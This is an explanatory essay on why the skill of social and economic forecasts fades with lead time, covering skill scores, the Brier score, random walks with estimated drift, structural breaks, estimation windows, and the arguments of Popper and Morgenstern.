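# How far ahead social forecasts can be trusted, and why their skill fades with lead time

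## Lead time, forecast skill and processes that change

A social forecast is a prediction about an economy, a government, a population or a technology. Most social forecasts are less accurate for more distant dates, and researchers disagree about how far ahead any of them should be trusted. US inflation is a convenient example because public bodies publish figures for both the near and the distant future. The median forecast of consumer price inflation for 2027 was 2.3 percent in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). In the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the trustees of the US public pension system assume that a closely related price index will rise 2.4 percent a year in 2028 and every year after it, including 2046.

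The two numbers are nearly the same, but forecasters revise the near one as news comes in. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), they expected inflation of 2.6 percent for 2026, and by the third quarter they expected 3.6 percent. Their forecast for average inflation over the ten years to 2035 was 2.30 percent both times. The trustees' 2.4 percent, unchanged from their 2025 report, is a judgment about where inflation settles, and hardly anything that happens this year is relevant to it.

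The *lead time* of a forecast is the time between making it and the moment it is about. Economists also call this the forecast horizon. The survey's figure for 2027 has a lead time of a little over a year, and the trustees' figure for 2046 has a lead time of twenty years.

### Error, benchmarks and skill

A single forecast can be right by luck, so measures of accuracy average over many forecasts. The most common is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose an economist's year-ahead inflation forecasts for four consecutive years are 3, 3, 2 and 4 percent, and the outcomes are 2, 4, 1 and 5 percent. Every forecast misses by one percentage point, so the mean squared error is 1. Because the errors are squared, one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point.

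An error of 1 is hard to judge by itself, since inflation may have been easy to predict in those years. Meteorologists met this problem long ago. The guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, separates accuracy from *skill*, which is accuracy relative to some simple reference. That reference is the *benchmark forecast*, and the formula is

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the benchmark).

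If the benchmark in the example is a long-run average of 3 percent, it misses by 1, 1, 2 and 2 points, and its mean squared error is 2.5. The economist's skill is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.6, which means the economist's mean squared error is 60 percent lower than the benchmark's. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts as accurate as the benchmark have a skill of zero. Worse forecasts have negative skill, which has no lower limit.

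The long-run average is one common benchmark. Another is no change, which repeats the latest value. For events that either happen or do not, the usual benchmark is the *base rate*, the share of similar cases in which the event has happened. The choice of benchmark can change the measured skill a good deal. If inflation in the year before the example was 3 percent, the no-change forecasts would have been 3, 2, 4 and 1 percent, with a mean squared error of 7.5, and the same economist's skill would rise to 0.87. The no-change forecasts do badly because the invented series jumps back and forth around its average.

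Actual inflation has varied more than that, and the ranking of the benchmarks can reverse. By the trustees' figures, US inflation averaged about 4.6 percent a year from 1969 to 2007, but only 2.63 percent over the last business cycle of that period, which began in 2001. From 2007 to 2019 it averaged 1.73 percent. A 2007 forecast of 3.5 percent for the coming cycle would have had 62 percent less squared error than the long-run average. Measured against a forecast of no change from the previous cycle's 2.63 percent, it has a skill of about −2.9, so readers need to know the benchmark to interpret a skill figure.

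Some published forecasts are effectively benchmarks themselves. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, observe that Federal Reserve officials' median projections for inflation two and three years ahead are almost always 2 percent, the Fed's target. A projection of 2 percent has no skill relative to a benchmark that always predicts 2 percent, though it can still be accurate when the Fed hits its target.

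The economists Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, use *content horizon* for the longest lead time at which a forecast still beats the long-run average. They note that weather services mostly stay within this horizon and seldom issue daily temperature forecasts to the public for more than seven days ahead.

### Probabilities and ranges

Many social forecasts give the probability of an event, such as a recession starting, a government falling or a border moving. The standard measure of their accuracy is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64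 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The score depends on both calibration and resolution. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, three quarters of the events they give a 75 percent chance occur. *Resolution* is how much the forecaster's probabilities differ between cases that turn out differently. Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts, in which the event happened 30 times.

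| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Times the event happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is decent except at the bottom, where two "impossible" events occurred. Resolution is visible in the last column: the event happened in 19 percent of the cases in one group and 88 percent in another, while the overall rate was 47 percent. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits exactly into such parts:

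Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall rate. Uncertainty, which forecasters cannot change, is the overall rate times one minus itself. Kolassa's values are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249 respectively, which give a score of 0.199 after allowing for rounding.

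A second forecaster who answered 47 percent to all 64 questions would be perfectly calibrated, because the event happens 47 percent of the time. All the forecasts would fall in one group, so resolution would be zero and the Brier score would equal the uncertainty, 0.249. The base rate is also the benchmark, so skill would be zero. The forecaster in the table is less well calibrated but has a skill of 1 − 0.199/0.249, or 0.2.

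A forecaster can be well calibrated without even knowing the base rate in advance. Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* (2022) that there are always ways to make the calibration error as small as one likes, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that randomized procedures can do this with no knowledge of the process behind the events. Expertise shows in resolution, the ability to separate more likely events from less likely ones. This distinction matters at long lead times, where a forecaster who has lost all resolution can keep an excellent calibration record by moving every forecast toward the base rate.

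Raw Brier scores can also make forecasts look more skilful than they are. For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, always forecasting a 1 percent chance scores about 0.01, which is close to the perfect score of 0 but involves no skill.

For quantities such as inflation or population, a forecaster can express uncertainty with a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The *coverage rate* is how often outcomes fall inside the interval. If a demographer issues 80 percent intervals for 50 countries and only 30 outcomes fall within them, coverage is 60 percent and the intervals were too narrow. Like good calibration, good coverage does not prove insight. Anyone can achieve it by making the intervals wide enough, so an evaluation has to consider their width as well.

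Some published ranges are not prediction intervals. The trustees set alternatives of 1.8 and 3.0 percent around their 2.4 percent inflation assumption, as part of a set of assumptions "intended to provide a reasonable range". They attach no probability to this range, so nobody can check whether it contains the outcome as often as it should. Inflation averaged between 1.8 and 3.0 percent in two of the six complete business cycles from 1969 to 2019.

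### Stationary and non-stationary processes

Every benchmark based on past data assumes something about how the past relates to the future. A *stationary process* is one whose average, variability and dependence on its own past stay the same over time. The share of boys among newborns in a large country is nearly stationary. It stays near 51 percent, and an unusual year is little help in predicting the next decade. Economists usually treat the quarterly growth rate of output as roughly stationary too. Shocks push such a series away from its average, but their effect fades.

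In a *non-stationary process*, at least one of those properties changes, so past data represent the future imperfectly. Birth rates are an example. In 2026 the Social Security trustees lowered their long-run fertility assumption from 1.9 to 1.75 children per woman. The CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), from a budget-policy group in Washington, attributes the change to the continuing decline in births. The average of past birth rates would have been a poor guide to that decline.

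The simplest non-stationary process is the *random walk*, in which each period's shock adds permanently to the last value. Share prices behave roughly like this from day to day: after a bad week, nothing pulls the index back to where it was. Many social series also have a *drift*, an average change per period on top of the shocks. In symbols,

next value = current value + drift + shock.

The US labor force, for example, grew by about 2.6 percent a year over the 1969–73 cycle, so a forecaster then would have assumed a large positive drift. In 2007–19 it grew by 0.5 percent a year. Because the drift had changed, a forecast that kept the old one would have missed by more each year.

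A structural break is a lasting change in the rules or parameters that generate a series. When the major economies gave up fixed exchange rates in the early 1970s, their currencies began to move far more from month to month, and they have done so ever since. Breaks are often less obvious. US inflation averaged 8.54 percent a year in 1973–79 and 1.73 percent in 2007–19. The fall could reflect a break in monetary policy, a slow wandering, or a stationary process with very long swings, and six business cycles are too few to tell which. The right "long-run average" depends on which explanation is correct. The mean for 1969–2019 is 3.89 percent, more than double the 1.73 percent of the last complete cycle, and the trustees chose neither figure.

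A long-run average is a meaningful benchmark only for a stationary series. A random walk has no level to return to, so the average of its record depends on when the record starts and stops. US consumer prices, for example, have risen about tenfold since 1960. The forecast "same as last year" is usually wrong by a few percent, while the average price level since 1960 is now wrong by roughly half. The formula above therefore gives the no-change forecast a very high skill score, although it only repeats last year's level. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, state more generally that for a series of this kind, measured skill against the average tends to 1 as the record lengthens, whatever the forecasts contain.

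They recommend using a no-change forecast as the benchmark for such series, or forecasting changes instead of levels. Galbraith and Tkacz forecast changes, converting prices into inflation rates and output into growth rates. Even then, predictability depends on the period each rate covers. Twelve-month inflation, measured every month, shares eleven months with the previous reading, so it is easier to predict than one-month inflation.

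### Error, skill and value

As lead time increases, a forecast's error can grow, its skill can fall, and it can stop being useful. Each of these can happen without the others, but people who doubt long-range forecasts often fail to distinguish them.

The safest claim is that expected squared error does not shrink as lead time increases, provided forecasters make full use of what they know. For a stationary series, the error rises until it equals the variance of the series and then stays there, while for a random walk it keeps rising.

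Skill depends on the ratio of the forecast's error to the benchmark's, so it also depends on how fast the benchmark's error grows. Suppose a town gains an average of 1,000 residents a year, with independent random shocks of about 1,000 a year. A forecaster who knows the average growth has a mean squared error of 1 million after one year and 20 million after twenty. The no-change benchmark also misses the growth, so its errors are 2 million and 420 million. Skill therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.95 even though the forecaster's error grows twentyfold. This happens only because the average growth stays constant and the forecaster knows its size, which is a demanding assumption for a social process over twenty years.

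A forecast's value depends on who uses it. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished value from quality, meaning the match between forecasts and outcomes. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has quality but no value. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses a simple model in which a user can pay a cost C to avoid a possible loss L. Acting pays whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If storing vaccine costs a health ministry a twentieth of the loss from an epidemic, the ministry should store it when the probability of an epidemic is above 5 percent. A forecast that raises the ministry's estimate from 2 to 8 percent changes its decision, but one that raises it from 20 to 60 percent does not.

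The same forecasts can therefore help one user and do nothing for another. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European weather center ECMWF. Users whose cost was about 0.3 of their loss could get up to 40 percent of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. In another set of the center's forecasts, Brier skill vanished after day 8, but a score that measures only how well forecasts separate events from non-events stayed above 40 percent through day 10. Forecasts with zero skill on one measure may therefore still help some users. This evidence comes from weather, where forecasters can check thousands of cases. Social forecasters seldom have a long enough record to make these comparisons.

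Researchers disagree about how these distinctions apply to lead times of ten or twenty years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the term "radical skeptics" for people who hold that small accidents compound so fast that long-range social forecasts are mostly worthless. Moderate meliorists expect predictability to fade at different rates on different subjects, and look for lasting skill in forecasts of slow-moving variables, such as national borders, that rarely change much within a few years. A third group holds that long-range forecasts can still be trusted when they give ranges, with probabilities that others can check, instead of single numbers.

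## How forecast error grows when data are short

This disagreement is partly about what kind of process a social series follows, which determines how fast forecast error grows. Error grows most slowly when the series always returns to the same average, and fastest when its growth rate can change without warning. In the formulas for both cases, h is the lead time in periods, usually years, and σ² is the variance of the shock in a single period.

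### A series that returns to its average

The simplest stationary process with some memory is the *first-order autoregression*. In each period the series keeps a fixed fraction φ of its last deviation from the average and receives a new shock:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + shock.

Suppose unemployment is 2 points above its average and φ is 0.8 a year. The best forecast is 1.6 points above average one year ahead, 0.8 points four years ahead and 0.2 points ten years ahead. In general, the best forecast of the deviation h years ahead is φ^h times the current deviation.

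The forecast misses because of shocks that have not happened yet. A shock in the final year counts in full. One that arrives a year earlier has shrunk to φ times its size by then, and one from two years earlier to φ² times its size. The shocks are independent, so their variances add:

error variance = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)).

Pollock, in *Forecasting*, derives the general version for stationary series. The error variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights on the shocks still to come, and it approaches the variance of the series itself as lead time increases. For the first-order autoregression, the error variance at lead time h is a fraction 1 − φ^(2h) of the variance of the series. A forecast of the long-run average has an error equal to the whole variance at every lead time, so the skill against it is

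skill = φ^(2h).

With φ = 0.8, skill is 0.64 at one year, 0.17 at four years and 0.01 at ten. Skill fades much more slowly when persistence is higher. With φ = 0.95 it is still 0.36 at ten years, while with φ = 0.5 it is close to zero after four.

Weather forecasts have a similar error curve for a different reason. Small mistakes about today's atmosphere grow roughly exponentially at first and then level off. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, explain that a forecast has lost all skill once its squared error reaches the ordinary variance of the weather. The error of a single model run keeps growing past that point. Once two runs are no longer related, their squared difference averages twice that variance, because each varies independently around the mean. The same holds for an economist who keeps predicting specific booms and slumps after losing all information about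 their timing. If the predictions vary as much as the economy does, their squared error is twice that of simply forecasting the long-run average, which is a skill of −1.

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows φ and the average exactly, so skill shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Real forecasters have to estimate both, and at long lead times the estimation error can outweigh the little skill that remains. Galbraith and Tkacz allow for this error and also report when skill falls below 10, 5 and 2 percent. With φ = 0.8 and no estimation error, skill falls below those levels in the sixth, seventh and ninth periods.

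The persistence of a series can also change over time. In *The Dynamic Persistence of Economic Shocks*, Baruník and Vácha (2025) estimated the persistence of US inflation and stock market volatility separately around each date. They found that persistence varied substantially and that forecasts were more accurate when they allowed for this variation. If φ rose from 0.8 to 0.9, skill at four periods would rise from 0.17 to 0.43, so one series can have different content horizons in different decades.

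### Shocks that never fade

If forecasters know the drift of a random walk, their best forecast is the current value plus h times the drift, and they miss by the sum of the h shocks still to come. Each shock has variance σ², so

error variance = hσ².

This growth is fairly slow. The typical error grows with the square root of lead time, so it doubles when lead time quadruples.

A growing series can follow a random walk or a fixed trend line with deviations that fade. Clements and Hendry (2000) compare these two descriptions in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*. If forecasters know the trend line and the deviations are independent from year to year, the error variance is the same at twenty years as at one. For a random walk, it is twenty times as large at twenty years as at one. But it may be hard to tell from the data which description is right.

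Fitting a trend line to a series that is really a random walk makes forecasters far too confident. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks that grew by an average of 2.5 percent a period, with typical shocks of 5 percent, and fitted a trend line to 100 observations of each. The usual formula gave the estimated growth rate a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the estimates across the simulated series was 0.51 points, about twelve times as large.

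### A drift estimated from a short record

Forecasters have to estimate the drift of a social series from past data. They usually take the average of the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, so this average equals the difference between the latest value and the value m years earlier, divided by m. Since each change contains an independent shock with variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²/m.

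To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by h. This also multiplies the mistake in it by h, and the variance of the mistake by h². The future shocks are independent of the past ones behind the estimate, so the two variances add:

error variance = σ²(h + h²/m).

The h is the accumulation of future shocks, which would be there even with a perfect estimate. The h²/m comes from extending a slightly wrong growth rate over a longer and longer period. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that uncertainty about parameters makes error variance grow with the square of lead time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply the formula to the costs of technologies. With σ² = 1, it gives these error variances:

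| Lead time h | Known drift | Drift from 50 changes | Drift from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 28 | 100 |

For forecasts one year ahead, the length of the record hardly matters. At twenty years, a forecaster who estimates the drift (the underlying growth rate) from five past changes has five times the expected squared error of one who knows it, and four fifths of that error comes from the drift estimate. The drift estimate accounts for half the expected squared error when the lead time h equals the record length m, and for more than half at longer lead times.

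From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the logarithm of the price of solar modules fell by 0.10 a year, with a σ of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives an error variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58. A third of this comes from uncertainty about the drift. The median forecast is 82 percent below the 2013 price, with about a 1 percent chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013.

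Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5 percent, because they allow a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next. They use a carry-over of 0.63, the value that best matched the errors of their hindcasts (forecasts of past dates made using only earlier data). Each shock eventually moves the price by 1.63 times its original size. At long lead times, this nearly doubles the error variance compared with independent shocks, so a forecast that assumes independence understates its likely error.

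The table also assumes that the forecaster knows σ. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes, and a short calm period can make the estimate much too small. Measured in units of the estimated variance, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.04 for 50 changes and 2 for five. A 95 percent prediction interval based on five changes has to be about 40 percent wider than one that treats σ as known.

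For a trend line, the error variance also grows with the square of lead time once the forecaster has to estimate the line, but from a much lower base. With T observations, Clements and Hendry's approximation is the variance of the deviations times

1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³.

A straight-line trend fitted to 20 annual observations, with independent deviations around it, has a forecast error variance 20 years ahead of about 2.4 times the variance of those deviations. A random walk with its drift estimated from 20 past annual changes has an error variance at the same lead time of 40 times the variance of the annual changes.

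Clements and Hendry also point out that error variance grows with h² only if the record stays the same length while lead time increases. If forecasters had ten years of data for every year of lead time, the error variance would be 1.1hσ², only 10% more than with a known drift. But a twenty-year forecast would need 200 years of data, all from a process with the same drift. Few social series are that long, and probably none of them kept the same drift throughout.

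### A drift that wanders

The growth rates of populations, labor forces and economies do change over decades. The simplest way to represent this is to let the drift itself follow a random walk, taking a step with variance q each year. A step in the first year of the forecast affects growth in all h years, so it moves the final level by h times its own size. A step in the second year counts h − 1 times, and a step in the last year counts once. Squaring these multiples and adding them gives

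added error variance = q(1² + 2² + … + h²) = q × h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6.

At long lead times this is roughly qh³/3, so doubling the lead time multiplies it by about eight.

If σ² is 1 and q is 0.01, the drift typically moves by a tenth of an ordinary shock each year. This movement adds 0.01 to the error variance at one year, 0.55 at five, 3.9 at ten and 28.7 at twenty, when all the ordinary shocks together contribute only 20. Errors in short-range forecasts would barely show this effect, because at one year it raises the error variance by only 1 percent.

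Farmer and Lafond mention that squared error can grow faster than h² when the drift varies, although in their hindcasts of up to twenty years the growth stayed close to h + h²/m. Those hindcasts covered the costs of improving technologies, so they do not show that birth rates or national incomes drift as steadily.

### Breaks at unknown dates

A drift can also stay constant for decades and then shift suddenly. If such a structural break has the same chance p every year, the chance of none in h years is (1 − p)^h. With p at 3 percent, breaks come once in 33 years on average, and the chance of none is 86 percent over five years, 74 percent over ten, and 54 percent over twenty.

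*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) builds this arithmetic into a forecasting method. In its model, the chance of staying in the current regime is the same each period, which gives a probability for every possible date of the next break. After a break, the new parameters come from a distribution estimated from all the earlier regimes. The forecast averages over the possible dates and parameters. The method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored future breaks, particularly at long lead times.

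The method depends on past breaks being a useful guide to future ones. If earlier regimes were similar to one another, the next will probably resemble them too, and a break does limited damage to the forecast. If they differed widely, forecasters can learn little from the data about what follows a break.

A short record also leaves the chance of a break very uncertain. Two breaks in 60 years suggest a yearly chance of about 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 11.5 percent. Across that interval, the chance of twenty years without a break falls from 92 percent to 9 percent, so a forecaster with this record cannot tell whether the current growth rate is likely to last that long.

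If breaks in the drift are permanent and equally likely to go up or down, the formula for wandering drift still gives the expected squared error, with q equal to p times the average squared size of a break. With p at 3 percent, breaks of about 0.58σ give q = 0.01, which adds the same 28.7 at twenty years as steady wandering does. But 54 percent of twenty-year periods have no break and so no added error, while in the other 46 percent the addition averages 63. A forecaster can therefore be accurate for decades with a method whose expected error is large.

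### How much history to use

The h²/m term shrinks as the record gets longer, but older data may come from a process that no longer exists. A longer *estimation window*, the stretch of past data used to fit a model, averages out more shocks but also includes more data from before the drift changed.

In the wandering-drift example with σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, a forecaster can estimate the current drift by averaging the last m changes. The shocks then add 1/m to the variance of the estimate, and the outdated drifts in the window add about qm/3. The total is 0.21 with a five-year window, falls to a minimum of 0.11 at 17 years, then rises to 0.18 at 50 years and 0.34 at 100. A twenty-year forecast multiplies the error in the drift by 20, and therefore its variance by 400, so a forecaster who uses a century of data does considerably worse than one who uses only the last 17 years.

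Giving recent years more weight than distant ones helps a little. With the best weights and an infinitely long record, the variance of the estimate falls to 0.095, about what ten or eleven years of data would give if the drift were constant. Any further history adds almost nothing to the estimate of today's growth rate.

Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, finds a similar trade-off in models that forecast one series from the common movements of many others. When the coefficients change smoothly, the error in estimating them is of order 1/√R + R/T, where R is the length of the window and T that of the whole record. The two parts balance when R grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so a record eight times as long justifies a window only about four times as long. Even this result favors long records, because the setup assumes the same total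 change whatever the record's length, which makes change slower in a longer record.

When a series breaks suddenly, the natural solution is to discard the data from before the break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example in which the mean of a series shifts after 250 observations and another 250 follow. The average of all 500 lies halfway between the old mean and the new one. Ten times as much data on each side would remove nearly all the sampling noise, but the average would still be halfway between the two means.

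Discarding all the older data can also be a mistake. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that including some data from before a break often improves forecasts. The old data bias the estimate toward the previous regime, but they also reduce its variance, which can outweigh the bias. In their analysis, a forecaster should use more of the old data when the break was small or recent, or when the series became noisier afterward. The old data are of little use if the series was much noisier before the break.

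Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give an exact formula for a random walk whose drift has shifted. Let k be the number of changes since the break, and let λ be the size of the shift divided by σ. For a window of m changes that reaches back past the break, the expected squared error of the estimated drift, in units of σ², is

λ²((m − k)/m)² + 1/m.

The first part is the squared bias from the old data, and the second is the sampling error. If the break was five years ago, the formula gives:

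| Size of the break | 5 years (new data only) | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5σ | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1σ | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

After a small break, the forecaster should use all forty years of data, and after a large one, almost none from before the break. For a break of 0.5σ, the best window is eight years, including three from before the break, and the squared error in the estimated drift is 0.16. This error is multiplied by h² in a forecast h years ahead. Even with the best window and no further break, a twenty-year forecast has an error variance of 84, compared with 20 for a forecaster who knows the new drift.

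To choose how much past data to use, a forecaster has to know when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Pick observe that this information is hardest to get when it matters most, because soon after a break there are too few new observations to measure its size. Once there are enough, the forecaster can rely on the new data alone, and the size of the break matters much less. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* reports that for series with persistent deviations, the best window of past data also depends on whether the break made the series more or less persistent.

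Breaks are hard to date even with good data. US output growth since the Second World War is one of the most studied series in economics, with about 70 years of quarterly data. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) looked for a single break in this series, using 54 versions of the record that ended between 2005 and 2018. In one model, the standard least-squares method placed the break near the beginning or end of the record in almost 40 percent of the versions. A weighted method always gave either 1966 or 1973, which are still seven years apart.

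Forecasters therefore often choose the window by trial, making hindcasts with windows of different lengths and keeping the length that would have worked best. For monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of 5 to 30 years at lead times of one and six months. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 5 to 10 years, and windows of 10 to 20 years were a good choice overall. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as the window lengthened to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Such trials are much weaker for long lead times, because a 60-year record contains only three separate twenty-year periods.

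An alternative that guards against unnoticed breaks is to average forecasts made with many different windows. Pesaran and Pick calculated how this changes the squared error one period ahead, compared with using the whole record of 100 observations. Averaging raised the error by about 0.01σ² if there had been no break, and lowered it by about a third of σ² if the drift had shifted by 1σ ten periods before the end. In a test on weekly returns for twenty stock index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

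All these methods improve the estimate of the current drift, but they don't reduce the error from changes in the drift after the forecast date. In the wandering-drift example, that error alone is 28.7 at twenty years.

### When skill rises with lead time

Skill against a no-change forecast can rise even as error grows, as it did for the growing town. This happens even for a stationary autoregression, where skill at a lead time of h years is (1 − φ^h)/2. With φ = 0.8, skill rises from 0.10 at one year to 0.45 at ten. By then the forecast is close to the long-run average, so most of the apparent skill comes from expecting an unusual value not to last.

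The town's forecaster knew the average growth. With a drift estimated from m past changes, the forecast has a mean squared error of σ²(h + h²/m), and the no-change forecast has one of hσ² + h² × drift². The skill is therefore

skill = 1 − (1 + h/m) ÷ (1 + h × drift²/σ²).

With σ = 1, a drift of 0.5 and 20 past changes, the results are:

| Lead time | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of no change | Skill |
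|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 15 | 35 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 0.67 |

The forecast's squared error grows 38-fold as the lead time rises from one year to twenty, while its skill quadruples. A year's drift is small compared with a year's shock, so knowing the drift helps little at short lead times. Over twenty years the drift adds up faster than the shocks, so even a rough estimate of it is valuable.

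Skill is negative when the drift is smaller than the standard error of its estimate (drift² < σ²/m). The forecaster is then mostly extending noise. With 20 past changes and σ = 1, this happens for any drift below about 0.22. A true drift of 0.2 gives a skill of −0.01 at one year and −0.11 at twenty. In this model, skill keeps the same sign at every lead time and moves further from zero as lead time grows.

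Farmer and Lafond's data include both kinds of series. For solar modules, the estimated drift of −0.10 is about four times its standard error of 0.026, so extending the trend is a much better choice than assuming no change. For crude oil, they estimated a drift of 0.01 from 23 years of prices with a σ of 0.07. The standard error is about 0.015, larger than the drift, so a forecaster would do better to assume the price will stay where it is.

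These results assume a constant drift. If the drift instead starts at 0.5 and wanders with q = 0.01, and the forecaster uses the best window of 17 years, skill relative to a no-change forecast is 0.11 at one year, peaks at about 0.38 at 17 years and falls to 0.30 at 60 years. Both forecasts miss future changes in drift. This shared error grows roughly with h³, so it eventually outweighs the advantage of knowing today's growth rate.

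## The case that long-range social forecasts have little value

The formulas above assume that forecasters know the size of a series' shocks, how much its drift varies and how often it breaks. Skeptics doubt that anyone knows this about a society ten or twenty years ahead. Some point to how small accidents grow, some to discoveries nobody has made yet, some to people's reactions, and some to events whose probability nobody can state. A reply to one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

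### Small accidents and path dependence

Tetlock and colleagues mention writers, including the economist Deirdre McCloskey and the essayist Nassim Taleb, who consider long-range forecasting impossible because history is path-dependent and sensitive to starting conditions. Sensitivity means that small initial differences grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error about the state of a country starts at 1 percent of the plausible range and doubles every year, it fills the whole range in less than seven years. Data ten times as accurate would delay this by only 3.3 years.

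A process is path-dependent when early accidents have lasting effects. In a simple model, two rival technologies start with one user each, and every new user copies an existing user chosen at random. Every eventual market share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, so the best forecast at the start is 50 percent, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. The economist Brian Arthur used models of this kind in the 1980s to explain how an inferior technology could win a market through early luck.

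But in the same model, once 60 of the first 100 users have the first technology, the best forecast of its eventual share is 60 percent, with a typical error of only 5 points, no matter how distant the date. Path dependence makes forecasts very poor while a pattern is forming and fairly good after it has set. National borders may behave somewhat like this.

A total can be predictable even when its parts are not. Nobody knows which couples will have a child next year, but demographers can forecast the number of births quite well because individual surprises mostly cancel. If forecast errors for 10,000 firms are independent, the typical error for their average is a hundredth of that for a single firm. Errors cancel less when firms face the same shocks. If the errors of any two firms have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error for the average never falls below about a third of a single firm's,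 however many firms are included. Wars, pandemics and financial crises affect a whole country at once, so the skeptics' argument still largely holds for national totals.

### Discoveries nobody has made

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could work out today what scientists will learn in twenty years would already know it. Popper applied the argument to whole societies, including all their forecasters, so by his reasoning a cleverer forecaster would not help.

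A political scientist in 1925, for example, had no scientific basis for including nuclear weapons in a forecast for 1950, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but Popper's argument does not rule out lucky guesses.

Popper acknowledged that his conclusion is narrower than it sounds. It applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and it allows for conditional predictions, such as how a rent freeze will affect the supply of apartments. An essay in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws* (1959) that Popper had constructed his opponents' position selectively. Both objections concern whom Popper refuted and don't challenge his two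 premises.

A better reply is that forecasters can sometimes predict the pace of progress without knowing its content. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs used no information about future inventions, yet their errors stayed close to a simple formula for up to twenty years. This method works for costs that fall through many small improvements. It cannot predict a wholly new technology, which may matter more for politics than a steady fall in the price of an old one.

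### People who react to forecasts and policies

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that economic forecasting fails in principle, because people read forecasts and change their plans. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off at a station before it. If Moriarty predicts Dover, Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and the reasoning never ends.

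When forecasting a quantity, a forecaster can often allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose farmers expect a grain price of $120, but the crop they plan to plant would actually sell for $150. For every dollar by which a published forecast exceeds $120, they plant enough extra grain to lower the price by 50 cents. A forecast of $150 would then lead to a price of $135, but a forecast of $140 would lead to a price of exactly $140. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous and the outcome stays within limits. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

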